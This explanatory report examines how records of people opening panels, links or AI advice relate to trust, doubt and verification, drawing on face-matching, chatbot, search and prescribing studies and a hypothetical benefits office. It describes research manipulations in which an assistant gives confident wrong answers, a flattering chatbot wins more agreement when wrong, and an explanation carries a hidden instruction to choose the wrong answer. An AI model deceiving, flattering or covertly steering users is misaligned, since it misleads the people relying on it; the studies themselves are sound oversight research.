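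A reviewer who doubts one recommendation may still trust the system as much as before. Reviewers who distrust the whole system should request more information on every claim, whereas those who doubt particular recommendations should do so only on claims that look odd. There is some evidence for both patterns. But people also ask for information because they can't make up their minds, because they would like someone else to decide, or because they look everything up.

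### When an assistant started giving wrong answers

If doubt leads people to request information, they should check more when a system's answers get worse. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Bassignana and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 917 people in the United States and Britain. In each of three rounds, participants had to answer three questions from three YouTube videos. One group had only the videos, while the others could also ask an AI assistant that had processed the videos.

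The assistant was helpful throughout for some of these participants. For the rest, it was helpful for two rounds, but in the third the researchers instructed it to give confident, plausible but wrong answers. In that round it was right 8 per cent of the time about short videos (under a minute) and 10 per cent about long ones (one to five minutes).

The software recorded whether people asked the assistant, watched the part of the video with the answer, or did both, and if both, in which order. Watching meant viewing more than half of that part. The table gives the share of answers in the third round that followed each pattern.

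| | Short videos, helpful AI | Short videos, deceptive AI | Long videos, helpful AI | Long videos, deceptive AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the AI, then watched the answer | 7.9% | 15.7% | 9.9% | 13.8% |
| Used only the AI | 42.3% | 39.7% | 58.8% | 51.3% |
| Number of answers | 468 | 453 | 444 | 450 |

With short videos, people checked the AI's answer against the video about twice as often when the assistant was deceptive. The deceived group had checked 8.8 per cent of answers this way in the second round, so the same people checked more once the answers went wrong. Because each person gave three answers per round, the figures are less certain than the totals suggest. Even if everyone treated all three questions alike, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from 1 to 15 percentage points. The smaller difference for long videos could easily be chance.

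Møller and colleagues think a minority of participants questioned answers that seemed implausible. That is probably right, since the study assigned the deceptive assistant at random. But the researchers asked about trust only once, at the end of the study, so they inferred doubt from participants' checking.

Most deceived participants didn't check. When people had not watched the relevant part of the video, they got only about 20 per cent of these questions right but rated their confidence at around 4.5 out of 5 on average.

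A check was also fairly weak evidence that the AI had been wrong. Suppose office reviewers checked at the short-video rates, 15.7 per cent of the time when the system was wrong and 7.9 per cent when it was right. If the system was wrong on 2 per cent of all claims, it would be wrong on only about 4 per cent of the claims they checked. Reviewers might have made some of those checks because they doubted the system, but their doubts would usually have been mistaken.

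### Asking for a verdict and asking for a score

A request for information can show trust or distrust, depending on what people ask for. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) studied people deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, as a border officer does with a passport. An AI program gave a verdict of "match" or "mismatch" and was right for 92.5 per cent of the pairs. The researchers told participants that the program could be wrong, but not how often.

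In the first experiment, 80 people each judged 160 pairs of faces. The verdict appeared with the faces for half of the pairs and only if the participant pressed a key for the other half. Participants pressed the key on 26.5 per cent of those trials. When they did, they agreed with the verdict more often than when it appeared automatically, mainly because they followed more of the correct verdicts. When the verdict was wrong, people did best if they had not asked to see it.

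In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict. The hidden item was now a similarity score, the program's percentage rating of how alike the two faces were. A score above 60 per cent meant a match. When people had to press a key to see the score, they did so on 12.6 per cent of trials. On those trials they agreed with the verdict less often than when they left the score hidden or when it appeared automatically.

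| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Already on screen | The faces | The faces and the verdict |
| What the key revealed | The verdict | The similarity score |
| Trials with a request | 26.5% | 12.6% |
| Agreement with the verdict after a request | Higher than when the verdict appeared automatically | Lower than when the score appeared automatically |
| Explanation by Kokje and colleagues | Indecision | Scepticism |

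Kokje and colleagues explain the two results differently. In the first experiment, people who could tell whether the faces matched didn't need the verdict. Those who couldn't decide asked for it and usually followed it, because they had little reason to prefer another answer. In the second, people who agreed with the verdict could accept it without asking for the score. Those who were sceptical asked for the score and often rejected the verdict anyway.

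Neither experiment measured indecision or scepticism, but the pattern of requests gives some support to the second explanation. People asked for the score on 19.9 per cent of trials with a wrong verdict and 12.0 per cent of trials with a correct one. If they had only been curious about how the program scored faces, they would probably have asked about equally often in both cases and would have had no particular reason to reject the verdict afterwards.

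Indecision could still account for part of the second result. Someone who finds a pair difficult may ask for the score, see 62 per cent, remain unsure and guess. Guessing lowers agreement with a program that is usually right, even if the person has no doubts about it. The analysis allowed for some pairs being harder on average, but not for a particular person struggling with a particular pair.

Scepticism also hurt people's accuracy when the verdict was correct, because they made more mistakes after asking for the score. When the verdict was wrong, their average accuracy was highest after a request, but there were too few such trials to show a clear difference. Only about 12 per cent of requests for the score concerned a wrong verdict, because correct verdicts were much more common.

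A third experiment recorded disagreement directly. Under one condition, it asked 86 people to judge each pair before seeing any advice. The verdict then appeared only if it contradicted their answer, which they could change. They changed it in 43.6 per cent of these cases. They kept their answer 40.8 per cent of the time when the verdict was right and they were wrong, and 83.9 per cent of the time when the verdict was wrong and they were right.

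People were also more confident when they rejected a wrong verdict than when they accepted a correct one. They seem to have been reluctant to give up a view once they had formed it, which must be true if the scepticism explanation is right. However, nobody had to request anything in this experiment. A stronger test would record people's first judgement and then let them choose whether to ask for the score.

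### Recording what people asked for

If a log recorded only "user pressed the help key", the first two face-matching experiments would look alike except for the number of requests. An analyst who interpreted every press as distrust would draw the opposite of the correct conclusion about the first experiment.

The same could happen on the benefits screen if the office hid the recommendation in a "suggestion" tab and added a "why?" tab with the system's reasons. One reviewer might open "suggestion" because they can't decide about a claim, another might open "why?" because they disagree with a recommendation, and a third might compare a recommendation with the payslip in the earnings panel. Each would have an access count of one, but only the third would have verified anything, because only the payslip is independent of the system.

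The similarity score was not independent evidence either, because it came from the same program as the verdict. If the program had misread a face, the score would probably have been misleading too. An office should therefore report separate counts of requests for recommendations, for the system's reasons and for independent evidence. It should also record what was already on the screen, because opening "why?" before seeing the recommendation may mean something different from opening it afterwards.

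### People who would rather not decide

Some people ask for advice because they dislike making decisions. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked 810 volunteers to judge whether each of ten statements about food, such as that pregnant women should eat for two, was a fact or a myth. One button revealed a decision prepared with ChatGPT, and another revealed an explanation. Four of the ten decisions were wrong. On average, people asked for the decision on 30 per cent of statements and the explanation on 23 per cent.

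The volunteers also completed a questionnaire about how they usually make decisions. One scale measured *buck-passing*, a tendency to leave decisions to others, with items such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me". Another measured *vigilance*, which here means gathering and weighing information carefully before deciding, rather than staying alert for something going wrong.

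People with high buck-passing scores asked for the AI's decision on 33 per cent of statements, compared with 25 per cent for people with low scores. The evidence for this link weakened after Mei and colleagues adjusted for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of chatbots (p = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). Vigilance scores did not predict how often people asked for either the decision or the explanation.

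The two scales did predict how long people spent on an explanation once they had opened it. The average was about 14 seconds. People one standard deviation above the average in vigilance spent about 2.4 seconds longer than people one standard deviation below it, while the same difference in buck-passing went with about 2.4 seconds less. These differences are too small for an office to use to identify its careful reviewers. Ranking people by how often they requested explanations would have been worse, because those who scored high on buck-passing would have ranked slightly higher.

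Two other results from this experiment also count against reading requests as distrust. People who thought chatbots usually or always give correct information asked for the AI's decision more often than people with a lower opinion of them. People who rated their knowledge of nutrition as average or below also asked more often than those who rated it above average. Both results make sense if people were asking for help because they didn't know the answer.

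When the AI's decision was wrong, people who had asked to see it judged the statement correctly 23 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for those who had not. When the decision was right, the figures were 90 and 84 per cent. People chose when to look, so they may have looked more often at statements they found hard. Even so, people who asked to see a wrong decision often went on to rely on it.

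### People who always check and people who never do

A request may reflect a person's habits more than anything about the recommendation. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with a chatbot's answer already on the page. Three of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People could click a button to open Google's results for the question, and they could also use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the addresses of the pages they visited.

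According to these logs, 82 people visited at least one website other than an AI tool on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Only 54 did so on some questions but not others. Whether the chatbot's answer was correct made no detectable difference to whether people visited such a site, but they were more likely to visit one when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot.

Trust was more strongly linked to checking. People who trusted chatbots less were more likely to visit other websites and to consult another AI tool, while those who trusted them more were more likely to send further messages to the chatbot on the page. Among the studies here, this is the best evidence that requests for independent information are associated with distrust.

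Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude people already had when they began, but they measured it after the six questions, half of which the chatbot had answered wrongly. Someone who checked every answer was more likely to discover the mistakes, and so might have given a lower trust rating. Low trust could therefore have led people to check, or checking could have lowered their trust. Asking about trust before the first question would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

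The habits themselves are harder to dismiss, although the study's design may have exaggerated them. Every page offered a search button, and participants knew that the extension was recording them. Most people dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who remained may have been unusual.

If reviewers differ this much, an analyst should compare each one with their own usual behaviour. Suppose two reviewers each doubt the recommendation on one claim in ten. The first opens the correspondence panel on all of those claims and on 95 per cent of the others. The second opens it on half of those claims and on 5 per cent of the others. When a reviewer opens the panel, the chance that they doubt the recommendation is still only about 10 per cent for the first reviewer, but about 53 per cent for the second.

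People became less likely to message the chatbot as they went through the questions. Yazan and colleagues attribute this to tiredness with the survey, but visits to other websites did not fall in the same way. Some participants may have tried the chatbot out of curiosity and lost interest after a question or two. Nobody asked them why, so this is a guess, but it is a good reason to look at when requests occur as well as how many there are.

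### Which sources went with better answers

People who consulted more AI sources gave more correct answers, while visits to other websites did not predict accuracy. A further analysis gives little support for checking with other AI tools, which Yazan and colleagues suggest as a possible strategy.

Suppose Ann consults a second chatbot on every question and gets five right, while Ben never does and gets three. The second chatbot might have helped Ann, or she might just be better at this kind of task. Comparing each person's answers on questions where they consulted more AI sources with their own answers on other questions would remove the difference in ability. When Yazan and colleagues made this kind of comparison, visiting more AI sources than usual made no difference, though many people never visited one, so the result depends on the fairly small number whose use varied.

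The choice of questions may explain why ordinary web searches had so little effect. The researchers picked questions on which online sources conflicted, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked which non-primate animals first showed that they recognised themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but many sources gave Asian elephants, which was also the chatbot's wrong answer. Someone who distrusted the chatbot and looked for independent evidence could easily find a page with the same mistake.

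The experiment also gave half of the participants a neutral chatbot and the other half a warm one that used emojis and told them they had asked an amazing question. The warm version did not detectably change how often people checked, but people agreed with it more when it was wrong. An auditor comparing only access counts would have had no reason to think one version was more dangerous.

### More trust, less time and slightly more clicks

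A much larger experiment seems at first to contradict the distrust reading. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) had 4,927 Americans read responses to nine search queries on topics such as vaccines, inflation and gun control. Most participants learned that AI had written the responses. After reading each response, participants rated whether it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

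Among people who saw AI responses, each extra point of trust was associated with 1.14 fewer seconds on the page and 0.107 more clicks. Across the full trust scale, that amounts to about seven fewer seconds and 0.6 more clicks. The paper concludes that people who trust AI more click more on its search results and spend less time evaluating them.

The analysis counted every click a person made on the task page, which included the five trust ratings and a question about sharing the response. Answering these six questions and moving to the next page would take about seven clicks, and the typical total was a little over eight, so most of the clicks must have been answers to the questionnaire. Only one of the five groups in the analysis, about a fifth of the participants, had reference links in the responses. The result is therefore very weak evidence of whether trusting people open more sources.

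The finding about time fits the distrust reading better, because people who trusted a response less stayed on the page longer. But that time included filling in the ratings, and someone unsure about a response may take longer to rate it without checking anything. Trust also accounted for only about 0.1 per cent of the variation in either clicks or time. With nearly 37,000 ratings, even a very weak relationship can be statistically significant.

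Comparing the groups gives clearer information about the links. People who received references made about 0.33 more clicks per page and spent about six seconds longer than people who saw the same AI responses without them. They also trusted the responses slightly more, by 0.09 of a point. Adding sources can therefore raise both trust and activity, so a rise in activity is not reliable evidence that trust has fallen.

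For seven of the nine queries, Li and Aral prepared a second version with one broken or irrelevant reference link, and each person in the reference group saw three of these versions. The bad links made no significant difference to trust, clicks or time. The researchers found no evidence that participants had noticed the bad links, even when one appeared on the first page, where people spent the most time.

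Most participants probably never opened the bad links. If all the extra clicks in the reference group were on links, people opened about one link for every three pages. A broken link looks the same as a working one until somebody clicks on it. Some people may instead have opened an irrelevant page without noticing that it didn't support the response, but the total number of clicks can't separate them from those who never looked. The log would have to record which link each person opened.

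### Separating doubt from what people do about it

*Scepticism* is doubt about whether a recommendation is right, and it can occur with or without verification and reliance. Suppose one reviewer has no doubts about a refusal, opens the earnings and savings panels because the office requires it, and accepts the refusal. Another doubts the refusal, opens the same panels, finds that the system was right, and also accepts the refusal.

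Only the second reviewer was sceptical, but both left identical logs and both relied on the system, so neither the logs nor the decisions show the difference. A questionnaire about general trust might not help, since the second reviewer may think highly of the system and have doubted only this claim.

Trust ratings can also change over time without a matching change in recorded behaviour. In AutoCAMS, trust ratings fell and recovered while checking stayed steady.

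The most useful extra information is often a provisional judgement that the reviewer records before making the request. If a reviewer has chosen "award" and then opens the system's reasons for recommending refusal, doubt about the recommendation is a likely explanation, whereas indecision is more likely if they chose "not sure". Recording a judgement takes time and may change the decision, because people can become attached to their first answer, as some did in the face-matching experiment. An office could ask for provisional judgements on only a random sample of claims.

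Asking reviewers why they opened something takes less effort, and their answers would be more believable if they matched the reviewers' behaviour. For example, reviewers who say they doubted a recommendation should reject more recommendations than those who say they were following a rule.

| What the person asks for | States of mind it fits | Observation that would help tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
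| A recommendation that is still hidden | Indecision, lack of knowledge, a wish to leave the decision to someone else, or curiosity | A provisional judgement and confidence rating before the request |
| The system's score or reasons for a recommendation already on screen | Doubt, indecision, or curiosity about how the system works | Whether the provisional judgement differed from the recommendation, and whether requests fade as the system becomes familiar |
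| Independent evidence, such as a payslip or the original video | Doubt about this recommendation, distrust of the system, habit, or obedience to a rule | The person's usual rate of opening the same item, a trust rating taken beforehand, and whether a rule required the request |
| Another AI system's answer | Doubt about the first answer, or a general preference for using AI | Whether the person also asks when they already agree with the first answer, and which answer they choose when the two differ |
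| A further reply from the same assistant | Trust in the assistant, confusion about its answer, doubt, or curiosity | The wording of the message, and whether the person also looks for evidence elsewhere |

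## Separating the recommendation's effect from other causes

Suppose the benefits office looks back at 200 recommendations and finds that reviewers accepted 75 per cent where they had opened many information panels and 90 per cent where they had opened few. Splitting the claims by difficulty shows that this gap can arise even if opening panels doesn't lead reviewers to reject recommendations and doubting a recommendation doesn't lead them to open more panels.

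| Recommendations accepted | Many requests | Few requests |
|---|---|---|
| Easy claims | 19 of 20 (95%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Hard claims | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| All claims | 75 of 100 (75%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |

Reviewers accepted 95 per cent of recommendations on easy claims and 70 per cent on hard ones, however many requests they made. The gap in the bottom row exists only because most of the claims with many requests were hard. Difficulty is a *confounder*, meaning it affects both the number of requests and the decision. If half the claims in each column had been hard, both acceptance rates would have been 82.5 per cent.

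The office has to judge difficulty from facts available before anyone opened a panel, such as the number of employers or a recent change in the household. If it classes a claim as hard because the reviewer spent a long time on it, the office sorts claims by the behaviour it wants to explain. Two groups may also be too few, because among the hard claims, those with many requests could still be harder than those with few.

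### What else moves the count

| Cause | Usual effect on the access count |
|---|---|
| Harder cases | Up |
| Time pressure | Down |
| Heavier workload | Down, when other tasks compete for attention |
| Practice | Up or down |
| Slow or awkward access | Down |
| Instructions to check | Up |
| Being observed | Probably up |
| Personal habit | Up for some people, down for others |

People open more items in hard cases partly because there is more to look up, so a higher count doesn't always mean a more complete check. In the AutoCAMS experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students opened a smaller share of the necessary readings for the hardest faults than for the simplest.

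The evidence on time pressure mostly concerns reliance and accuracy, but it also suggests that people check less when rushed. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people with an automated aid searched X-rays less when short of time. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of AI advice in pathology, the same 28 people had an average reliance score of 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports faster responses and worse detection under high time pressure. However, relying more on an aid can be sensible in a hurry. In Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment, the aid was right 92.3 per cent of the time and improved people's accuracy most when they had only two seconds to look at the faces.

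Time pressure is also easy to confuse with difficulty. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2020), 109 medical students and clinicians answered 16 clinical questions from memory, then again with a literature search limited to three, six or nine minutes. Searching raised the share of correct answers by 28.6 percentage points under low time pressure and 10.3 points under high. But the researchers inferred time pressure from participants' ratings of whether they had had enough time, and hard questions can also make people feel short of time.

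Workload has less consistent effects. Competing tasks can lead to complacency, but Lyell and colleagues found that neither more complex prescribing tasks nor interruptions affected the number of automation bias errors. With practice, people may check less or more. The AutoCAMS students opened fewer of the relevant readings over time, while one group in Bagheri and Jamieson's flight simulation looked at the gauges more often as the session went on.

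*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a common assumption in models of monitoring, that people look at information according to its expected value and the effort needed to reach it. A large trial supports the part about effort. In *Effect of Integrating Access to a Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*, Neprash, Vock and colleagues (2022) studied 309 clinicians in 43 Minnesota clinics. The state keeps a database of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs, which clinicians normally reached by logging in to a separate website. In 21 randomly chosen clinics, clinicians could open it directly from the patient's record, and their look-ups rose by 60 per cent relative to the other clinics.

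Instructions can have an even larger effect. *Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Reminder Emails, Program Use, and Prescribing* (Sacarny, Avilova and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,872 Minnesota clinicians who had not followed the rules on using the same database. Within 60 days, 11.8 per cent of those who received no email had taken the step they had been neglecting, such as opening an account or searching more often. The figure was 25.9 per cent for those emailed about the clinical benefits and 38.3 per cent for those emailed about the legal requirement.

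The legal email may have worked better partly because it suggested that somebody was watching. Sacarny and colleagues say it may have signalled possible enforcement, though it also told some clinicians about a law they didn't know. But making pilots feel accountable had no significant effect on their performance in an experiment by Mosier and colleagues, and stressing legal responsibility did not significantly increase checking in the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues. Participants in an experiment may already expect someone to evaluate them, which would leave little room for a further effect.

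### Four useful comparisons

Comparing people with and without the aid shows its overall effect. Skitka's students without an aid missed almost none of the six events that the aid failed to announce, so the events can't have been too hard to notice. The prescribing experiment included scenarios without alerts for the same purpose. But reviewers open panels to work out the answer when they have no recommendation, and to check the recommendation when they have one. If the average falls from five panels to two when the system is on, the comparison can't show whether reviewers became careless or used the recommendation to identify the two panels that matter.

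Researchers can leave the system on throughout and compare how people check correct and incorrect recommendations. In an office, however, the system is probably wrong more often on unusual claims, which reviewers would check more anyway. Yazan and colleagues avoided this problem by randomising which questions the chatbot answered correctly for each person. They detected no reaction to wrong answers, but a moderate one is still possible. A 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from their model runs from roughly 40 per cent lower odds of visiting a website other than an AI tool when the answer was wrong to 70 per cent higher. A lack of reaction is also hard to interpret, because people can't react to an error they could only notice by opening the evidence.

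Difficulty may have affected this comparison in the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues. They gave wrong advice on the pairs of faces that a real recognition program had scored closest to borderline. This choice was realistic, but those pairs may also have been harder for people. Participants judged every pair before seeing the advice, so the researchers could at least measure how the advice changed people's answers on the same pair.

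*Planted errors* are wrong recommendations that the evaluator inserts. In the maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, six of the 30 test recommendations were wrong, in random positions. An office could alter the recommendation on randomly chosen claims and stop any wrong decision before it reached the claimant. The analyst would then know where each error was and which panel exposed it, and the altered claims would be no harder than the rest on average. Kupfer and colleagues also suggest using planted errors for training, by pointing them out to people who overlook them.

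Reviewers may handle planted errors differently from natural ones, especially if the planted ones are more obvious. Planting errors also changes how much checking is worthwhile. If a system is right on 98 per cent of claims and the office plants errors on another 2 per cent, reviewers see about 96 per cent accuracy. On the earlier figures, checking is worthwhile when accuracy is below about 96.9 per cent, so reviewers who noticed the change would have good reason to check more than they normally do.

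Comparing people with their own earlier behaviour removes stable differences in skill and habit. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), 66 people completed two baseline puzzles and five main ones. The researchers included each person's baseline score in the analysis. They also included the smallest number of moves needed to solve each puzzle, as a measure of its difficulty.

The Minnesota trial shows how much a baseline can matter.

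| Look-ups per clinician per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics with direct access | 8.8 | 14.8 | +68% |
| Other clinics | 6.6 | 6.9 | +5% |

Clinicians in the clinics given direct access had made more look-ups to begin with, so comparing only the "after" figures would wrongly suggest that direct access more than doubled look-ups. Dividing 1.68 by 1.05 gives the 60 per cent increase that Neprash and colleagues report.

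A baseline measured before a trial can't account for changes that happen during it. In January 2021, about four months into the trial, Minnesota began requiring clinicians to consult the database before first prescribing most opioids, and look-ups rose in both groups. The researchers needed the comparison clinics to separate the effect of the new access from that of the law.

### Modelling several causes at once

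A statistical model can estimate the effect of each recorded cause while holding the others constant. If the outcome is whether someone opened the critical item, the usual choice is a *logistic model*. It uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

log odds of opening = baseline + a × (recommendation wrong) + b × (claim hard) + c × (deadline short) + person effect + case effect

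If a is 0.69, a wrong recommendation doubles the odds that a reviewer opens the item. A reviewer who would otherwise open it 50 per cent of the time opens it 67 per cent of the time, and one who would otherwise open it 90 per cent of the time opens it about 95 per cent.

The last two terms are included because several answers from one person or about one item are not independent, as *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) explains. If 20 reviewers each handle 50 claims, the log has 1,000 rows, but if each reviewer either always or never opens the correspondence panel, those rows contain only about 20 reviewers' worth of evidence on what kind of person opens it. The person effect gives each reviewer their own starting point, and the case effect does the same for each claim.

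Differences between people can have very large effects. In the model fitted by Yazan and colleagues, a typical participant who received a wrong answer has about a 60 per cent chance of visiting a website other than an AI tool. For an otherwise similar person, the chance is under 1 per cent if their tendency to visit such sites is one standard deviation below average, and over 99 per cent if it is one standard deviation above.

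The model assumes that a standard person effect is unrelated to the other causes. If managers give the hard claims to the most careful reviewers, that assumption fails, and the estimated effect of difficulty may include some of those reviewers' care. Adding each reviewer's average claim difficulty to the model, and measuring each claim's difficulty relative to that average, separates the effect of difficulty from differences between reviewers.

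For access counts, a *negative binomial model* is often suitable:

log expected count = log(items available) + baseline + the same causes + person effect + case effect

The first term adjusts for the size of the file, so that four requests on a claim with eight panels count as the same rate as eight requests on a claim with 16. This assumes that reviewers open twice as many panels when a claim has twice as many. If that seems unlikely, the analyst can estimate the relationship in the model instead.

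The Poisson model, the simplest for counts, assumes the variance equals the mean. Clicks usually vary more than that because some people open far more than others. The negative binomial model sets the variance at mean + k × mean², where k measures the extra variation. With a mean of four requests and k = 0.5, the variance is 12 instead of 4. Ignoring the extra variation makes the results look more certain than they are. *OtherTube* (2022), a study of a tool for exchanging YouTube recommendations with strangers, used the negative binomial model for daily clicks on a button. Neprash and colleagues kept the Poisson model but added a term for the extra variation.

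### Leaving out the people who opened nothing

The analysis in *OtherTube* included only users who had clicked the button on at least three days, so the results may not apply to people who used it less. A day without a click can count as zero if the person used the system that day.

Analysing view time only in cases where someone opened a panel can reverse a result. Suppose reviewers open the earnings panel on 40 of 100 claims and read it for 30 seconds each time. After a warning about errors, they open it on 80 of 100 similar claims, reading it for 30 seconds on 40 of them and 10 seconds on the other 40. Average view time per opened panel falls from 30 to 20 seconds, but the average across all claims rises from 12 to 16 seconds.

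| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with the panel opened | 40 | 80 |
| Average view time when opened | 30 s | 20 s |
| Average view time over all 100 claims | 12 s | 16 s |

The middle row suggests that reviewers became less careful, although they spent more time on the evidence overall. An analyst should therefore report how often people opened the item and count unopened items as zero in the average view time. The prescribing study's view-time figures leave out scenarios in which students opened nothing, so the same caution applies to them.

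Van der Vegt and colleagues similarly discarded 85 of 1,744 answers because the participant had not searched. Excluding them probably changed the result little. Searching improved the share of correct answers by 19.6 percentage points in the remaining data, and this would fall to about 18.6 points if the discarded answers were included and showed no net improvement.

### Careful people open more and notice more

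Even a good model can't adjust for factors that nobody recorded, such as how careful each reviewer is. A careful reviewer may open more panels, read them more closely and remember more about earlier claims. That reviewer will catch more errors, but making a careless colleague open the same panels might help very little.

In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, the number of detail pages participants visited in the first task had a 0.49 correlation with the number of suitable applicants they chose. Warned participants visited roughly seven extra pages. If the correlation were entirely due to the pages' effect on choices, those extra pages should have led them to choose about 0.25 more suitable applicants on average. The actual difference was 0.29, but it was not statistically significant. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to distinguish a useful effect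 of opening pages from no effect.

### Changing access at random

One solution is to randomise how easy the information is to open. For example, the earnings panel could open instantly on a random half of the claims with planted errors and take ten seconds to open on the rest.

| | Slow panel | Fast panel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel opened | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Error caught | 41% | 50% | 9 points |

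Careful reviewers are equally likely to get either version, so their care can't explain the difference. Dividing 9 by 30 gives 0.30, so on claims where the faster panel led someone to open it, opening it raised the chance of catching the error by about 30 percentage points. This figure doesn't apply to reviewers who would always or never open the panel.

The Minnesota access trial randomised access, which is the first step, but it doesn't provide the second because Neprash and colleagues did not measure prescribing. The new tool also came with an alert about patients who had received several opioid prescriptions, so the trial can't show how much of the increase came from easier access and how much from the alert.

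The email trial did measure prescribing, and neither email had a detectable effect on it. Clinicians in the control group averaged 0.92 searches over 60 days, and the legal email increased that average by 0.58. Looking up a patient may seldom have changed these clinicians' decisions. The extra searches may also have been too few to produce a detectable effect, since they were far fewer than the patients taking opioids.

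The division above works only if the panel's speed affects decisions solely by changing whether people open it. A rule that required reviewers to open a slow panel before every refusal would break this condition, because some might award the claim to avoid the wait. Something similar happened in Kentucky, where a 2012 law required doctors to check a prescription database before prescribing certain drugs. Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2024), in *Hassle Costs versus Information*, found that prescribing fell even for patients with no history of opioid use, whose records gave doctors no reason to prescribe less. According to the American Economic Association's *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Opioids* (2024), the inconvenience of checking explained nearly 70 per cent of the overall fall.

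*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* points out that people may take the presence of source links as a sign of credibility without clicking on them. Hiding the evidence completely from one group could therefore also change how credible the recommendation seems to that group. Both groups should see the same panel titles or links, and only the effort of opening them should differ.

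Another solution is to show the critical item by default, as Skitka did with the ordinary readings in her written scenarios. If people still followed the automation, it was unlikely to be because they had failed to look for other information. In the benefits office, suppose reviewers miss 40 per cent of planted errors when the earnings panel starts closed and 25 per cent when it starts open. Having to open the panel then accounts for 15 percentage points of the misses, and the remaining 25 points need another explanation. The group with the open panel has no access count for that item, because reviewers don't need to request it.

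*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) compares help that participants request with help that software chooses to give. In one version, participants click to ask for AI assistance and have a limited number of requests. In the other, an automated policy decides when to show it. When the policy withholds help, participants see a message saying the AI system has determined that assistance is not required. That message could itself make people more confident, so withholding help this way is different from leaving a panel closed.

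Wanting information and getting it can also have separate effects. In one part of the experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an available AI recommendation appears automatically. In another part, participants see it only if they correctly complete a timed entry task, so the researchers can identify people who tried to get the advice but never saw it. However, people who complete the entry in time may be quicker or more careful than those who fail. On practice cases, an experimenter could randomly decide whether each request succeeds, so that those who saw the information and those who didn't would have been equally keen to see it.

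## Testing clicks against what people took in

An access log can show that 70 of 100 reviewers opened the earnings panel. To learn how many of them took in the employer's letter, the office needs a second measurement without the log's weaknesses. View time is a poor choice because it comes from the same log and keeps running while the reviewer answers the phone. A question about the letter works better because a reviewer who hadn't read it would struggle to answer.

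The office should also decide in advance what would count as agreement. Suppose 42 of the 70 can say that the job had ended. A manager who likes the access count will stress that most had read the letter, while a critic will stress that 40 per cent had not. If they had agreed beforehand to require at least 80 per cent to answer correctly, both would have to accept that the measure had failed. They also need to set a maximum share of correct answers for the 30 reviewers who left the panel closed. If half of those answer correctly too, the question is easy to guess or the same fact appears elsewhere in the file.

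### Choosing a second measurement

| Method | What it detects | What it can miss | How it disturbs the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall question | Whether people can state what an item showed | Things they noticed and forgot | People read differently once they expect questions |
| Recognition test | Whether people can pick out what an item showed | Lucky guesses and poor understanding | As for recall, and the options may give hints |
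| Eye tracking | Where people looked and for how long | Whether they took in what they looked at | People must sit fairly still and know that a device is recording them |
| Thinking aloud | What people are trying to do | Quick or habitual steps | Talking takes time and may make people more careful |
| Planted contradiction | Whether people report or act on a conflict | Conflicts they noticed and ignored | Very little, until somebody finds one |

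Some of the AutoCAMS students may have worked out their answers from the decision they had just made, so a good recall question has a correct answer that the recommendation doesn't suggest.

Eye tracking shares a weakness with access logs, since people can look at something without taking it in. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched scans for lung nodules. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last scan. Twenty radiologists didn't report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it.

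The results of a planted contradiction depend heavily on what the researcher plants. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 doctors four written radiology reports, with three minutes for each. One report contained a stray sentence in a passage about bones. Of the 46 doctors whose sentence described a normal eye examination, ten (21.7 per cent) pointed it out. The other 44 saw a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 33 of them (75 per cent) pointed it out. An evaluator who used only the television line would have thought the doctors much more careful readers than one who used only the eye examination. Some doctors may also have noticed the sentence without mentioning it, because nobody asked them about it directly.

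Neither sentence affected the patient's diagnosis, so a doctor could reasonably have skimmed both. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) had a similar problem. Participants predicted whether university students would drop out, saw an AI suggestion, and then made a final choice. One of the AI's explanations contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87 per cent of the participants tested didn't follow it.

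The researchers first thought these people hadn't taken the task seriously. But across the study, final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.8 per cent for those that took over 20 seconds. People may have spent longer on harder cases. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. People generally spent about half as long on a suggestion when it agreed with them, so few had much reason to read this explanation closely. Spillner and colleagues concluded that they had designed the test badly.

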